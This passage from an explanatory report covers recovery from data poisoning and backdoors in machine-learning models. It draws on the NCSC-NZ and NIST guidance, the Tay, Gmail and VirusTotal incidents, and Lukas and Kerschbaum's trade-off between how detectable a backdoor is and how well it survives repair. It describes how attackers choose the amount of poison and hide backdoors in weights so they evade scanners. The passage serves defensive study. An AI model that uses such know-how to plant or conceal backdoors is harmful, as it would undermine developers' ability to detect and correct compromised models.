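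*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, advises organisations to keep a registry of tested and approved model versions that they can roll back to. It also recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, and comparing several models, though NCSC-NZ acknowledges that the comparison may be impractical for lower-risk uses. It lists pruning and fine-tuning too, which often reduce performance. NIST includes the same two repairs in its taxonomy but cautions that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. The language-model experiments described earlier support that caution.

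### Recovery in documented incidents

Public accounts of poisoning in deployed systems are few and contain very little about recovery. NIST describes three cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours because users had poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

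Of the three cases, NIST reports the operator's response only for Tay, which was withdrawn. There is no account of how Google or VirusTotal corrected their systems, or of any test for remaining damage. NCSC-NZ says that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but its case study does not name them or describe what they did afterwards.

All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers relied on this. Rolling back to a version from before the attack should therefore have removed that poison. But rolling back a spam filter or malware scanner also removes what it has since learned about new threats, so the operator would have to replay the legitimate updates. Such incidents are poorly recorded, so the evidence on whether recovery works comes almost entirely from experiments.

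### Why strong poison may be easier to detect

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that defenders underestimate their chances when they judge detection and repair separately. Adding more poisoned samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, so an attacker who wants it to survive has to avoid adding too many or too few.

The detector first makes a repaired copy of the suspect model. It then searches for a patch that fools the original but not the copy, which helps distinguish planted triggers from patterns that would fool any similar model. The table shows results for a small patch trigger. Detectability is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of backdoored and clean models.

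| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

The repair method fine-tuned each model on a small set of clean images while pushing its internal representations away from the original ones and keeping its weights close to their original values. A model counted as repaired if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. With clean images equal to 1% of the training set, the method repaired CIFAR-10 models against all six published attacks, but ImageNet models needed 2.5%.

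The evidence is stronger for detection than for repair. On CIFAR-10, removing a backdoor lowered accuracy by about one point when it was planted with 10 images and by nearly two when it was planted with 2,000, a small difference for 200 times as much poison. Detection on CIFAR-10 was also far from reliable, since detectability barely rose once the attack worked almost every time. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured only the attack success rate after repair, so some repaired models might have failed a retuning test.

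The trade-off also depends on the attacker controlling only the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum simulated an attacker who controlled training and stored the backdoor in a small subset of the weights. After repair, the attack still worked at least 75% of the time, and detectability was at most 0.66. A developer who downloads a model from an unknown source may face this kind of attacker.

### Combining detection and repair

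If the trade-off holds, a defender should repair even models that pass a scan, and retrain or reject those that fail. The invented figures below show why, under the assumption that, for a given amount of poison, a backdoor is equally likely to survive repair whether or not the scan detects it.

| Amount of poison | Chance of detection | Chance of surviving repair | Chance of getting past both |
|---|---|---|---|
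| Small | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Large | 95% | 60% | 3% |

If the defender used only detection, the attacker would use a small amount of poison and succeed 80% of the time. If the defender used only repair, a large amount would succeed 60% of the time. When the defender uses both, the attacker's best choice is a moderate amount, which succeeds only 12% of the time. However, the defender then repairs some clean models unnecessarily, which reduces their accuracy somewhat, and rejects others because of false alarms.

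Later results support parts of the argument. In Min and colleagues' tests of one pruning method, retuning brought back most backdoors planted with 5% of the data but not a faint one planted with 1%. Microsoft's finding that backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned training data is also consistent with the argument, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears often in its training data.

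Other results do not fit a simple trade-off. Yan and colleagues found that heavy training on poisoned data could also make a backdoor harder to detect. The filters Draganov and colleagues tested missed almost all the poison even when it made up the entire dataset. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived later training without affecting results on ordinary tests, although a dedicated scanner might have found them.

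These studies do not show whether language model backdoors that are harder to detect are easier to remove, because they did not test detection and repair together. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines stealth and persistence as separate measures. Testing for a trade-off would require measuring both on the same backdoors, with different amounts of poison. Until then, a defender should not assume that a backdoor missed by a scanner would be easy to remove.
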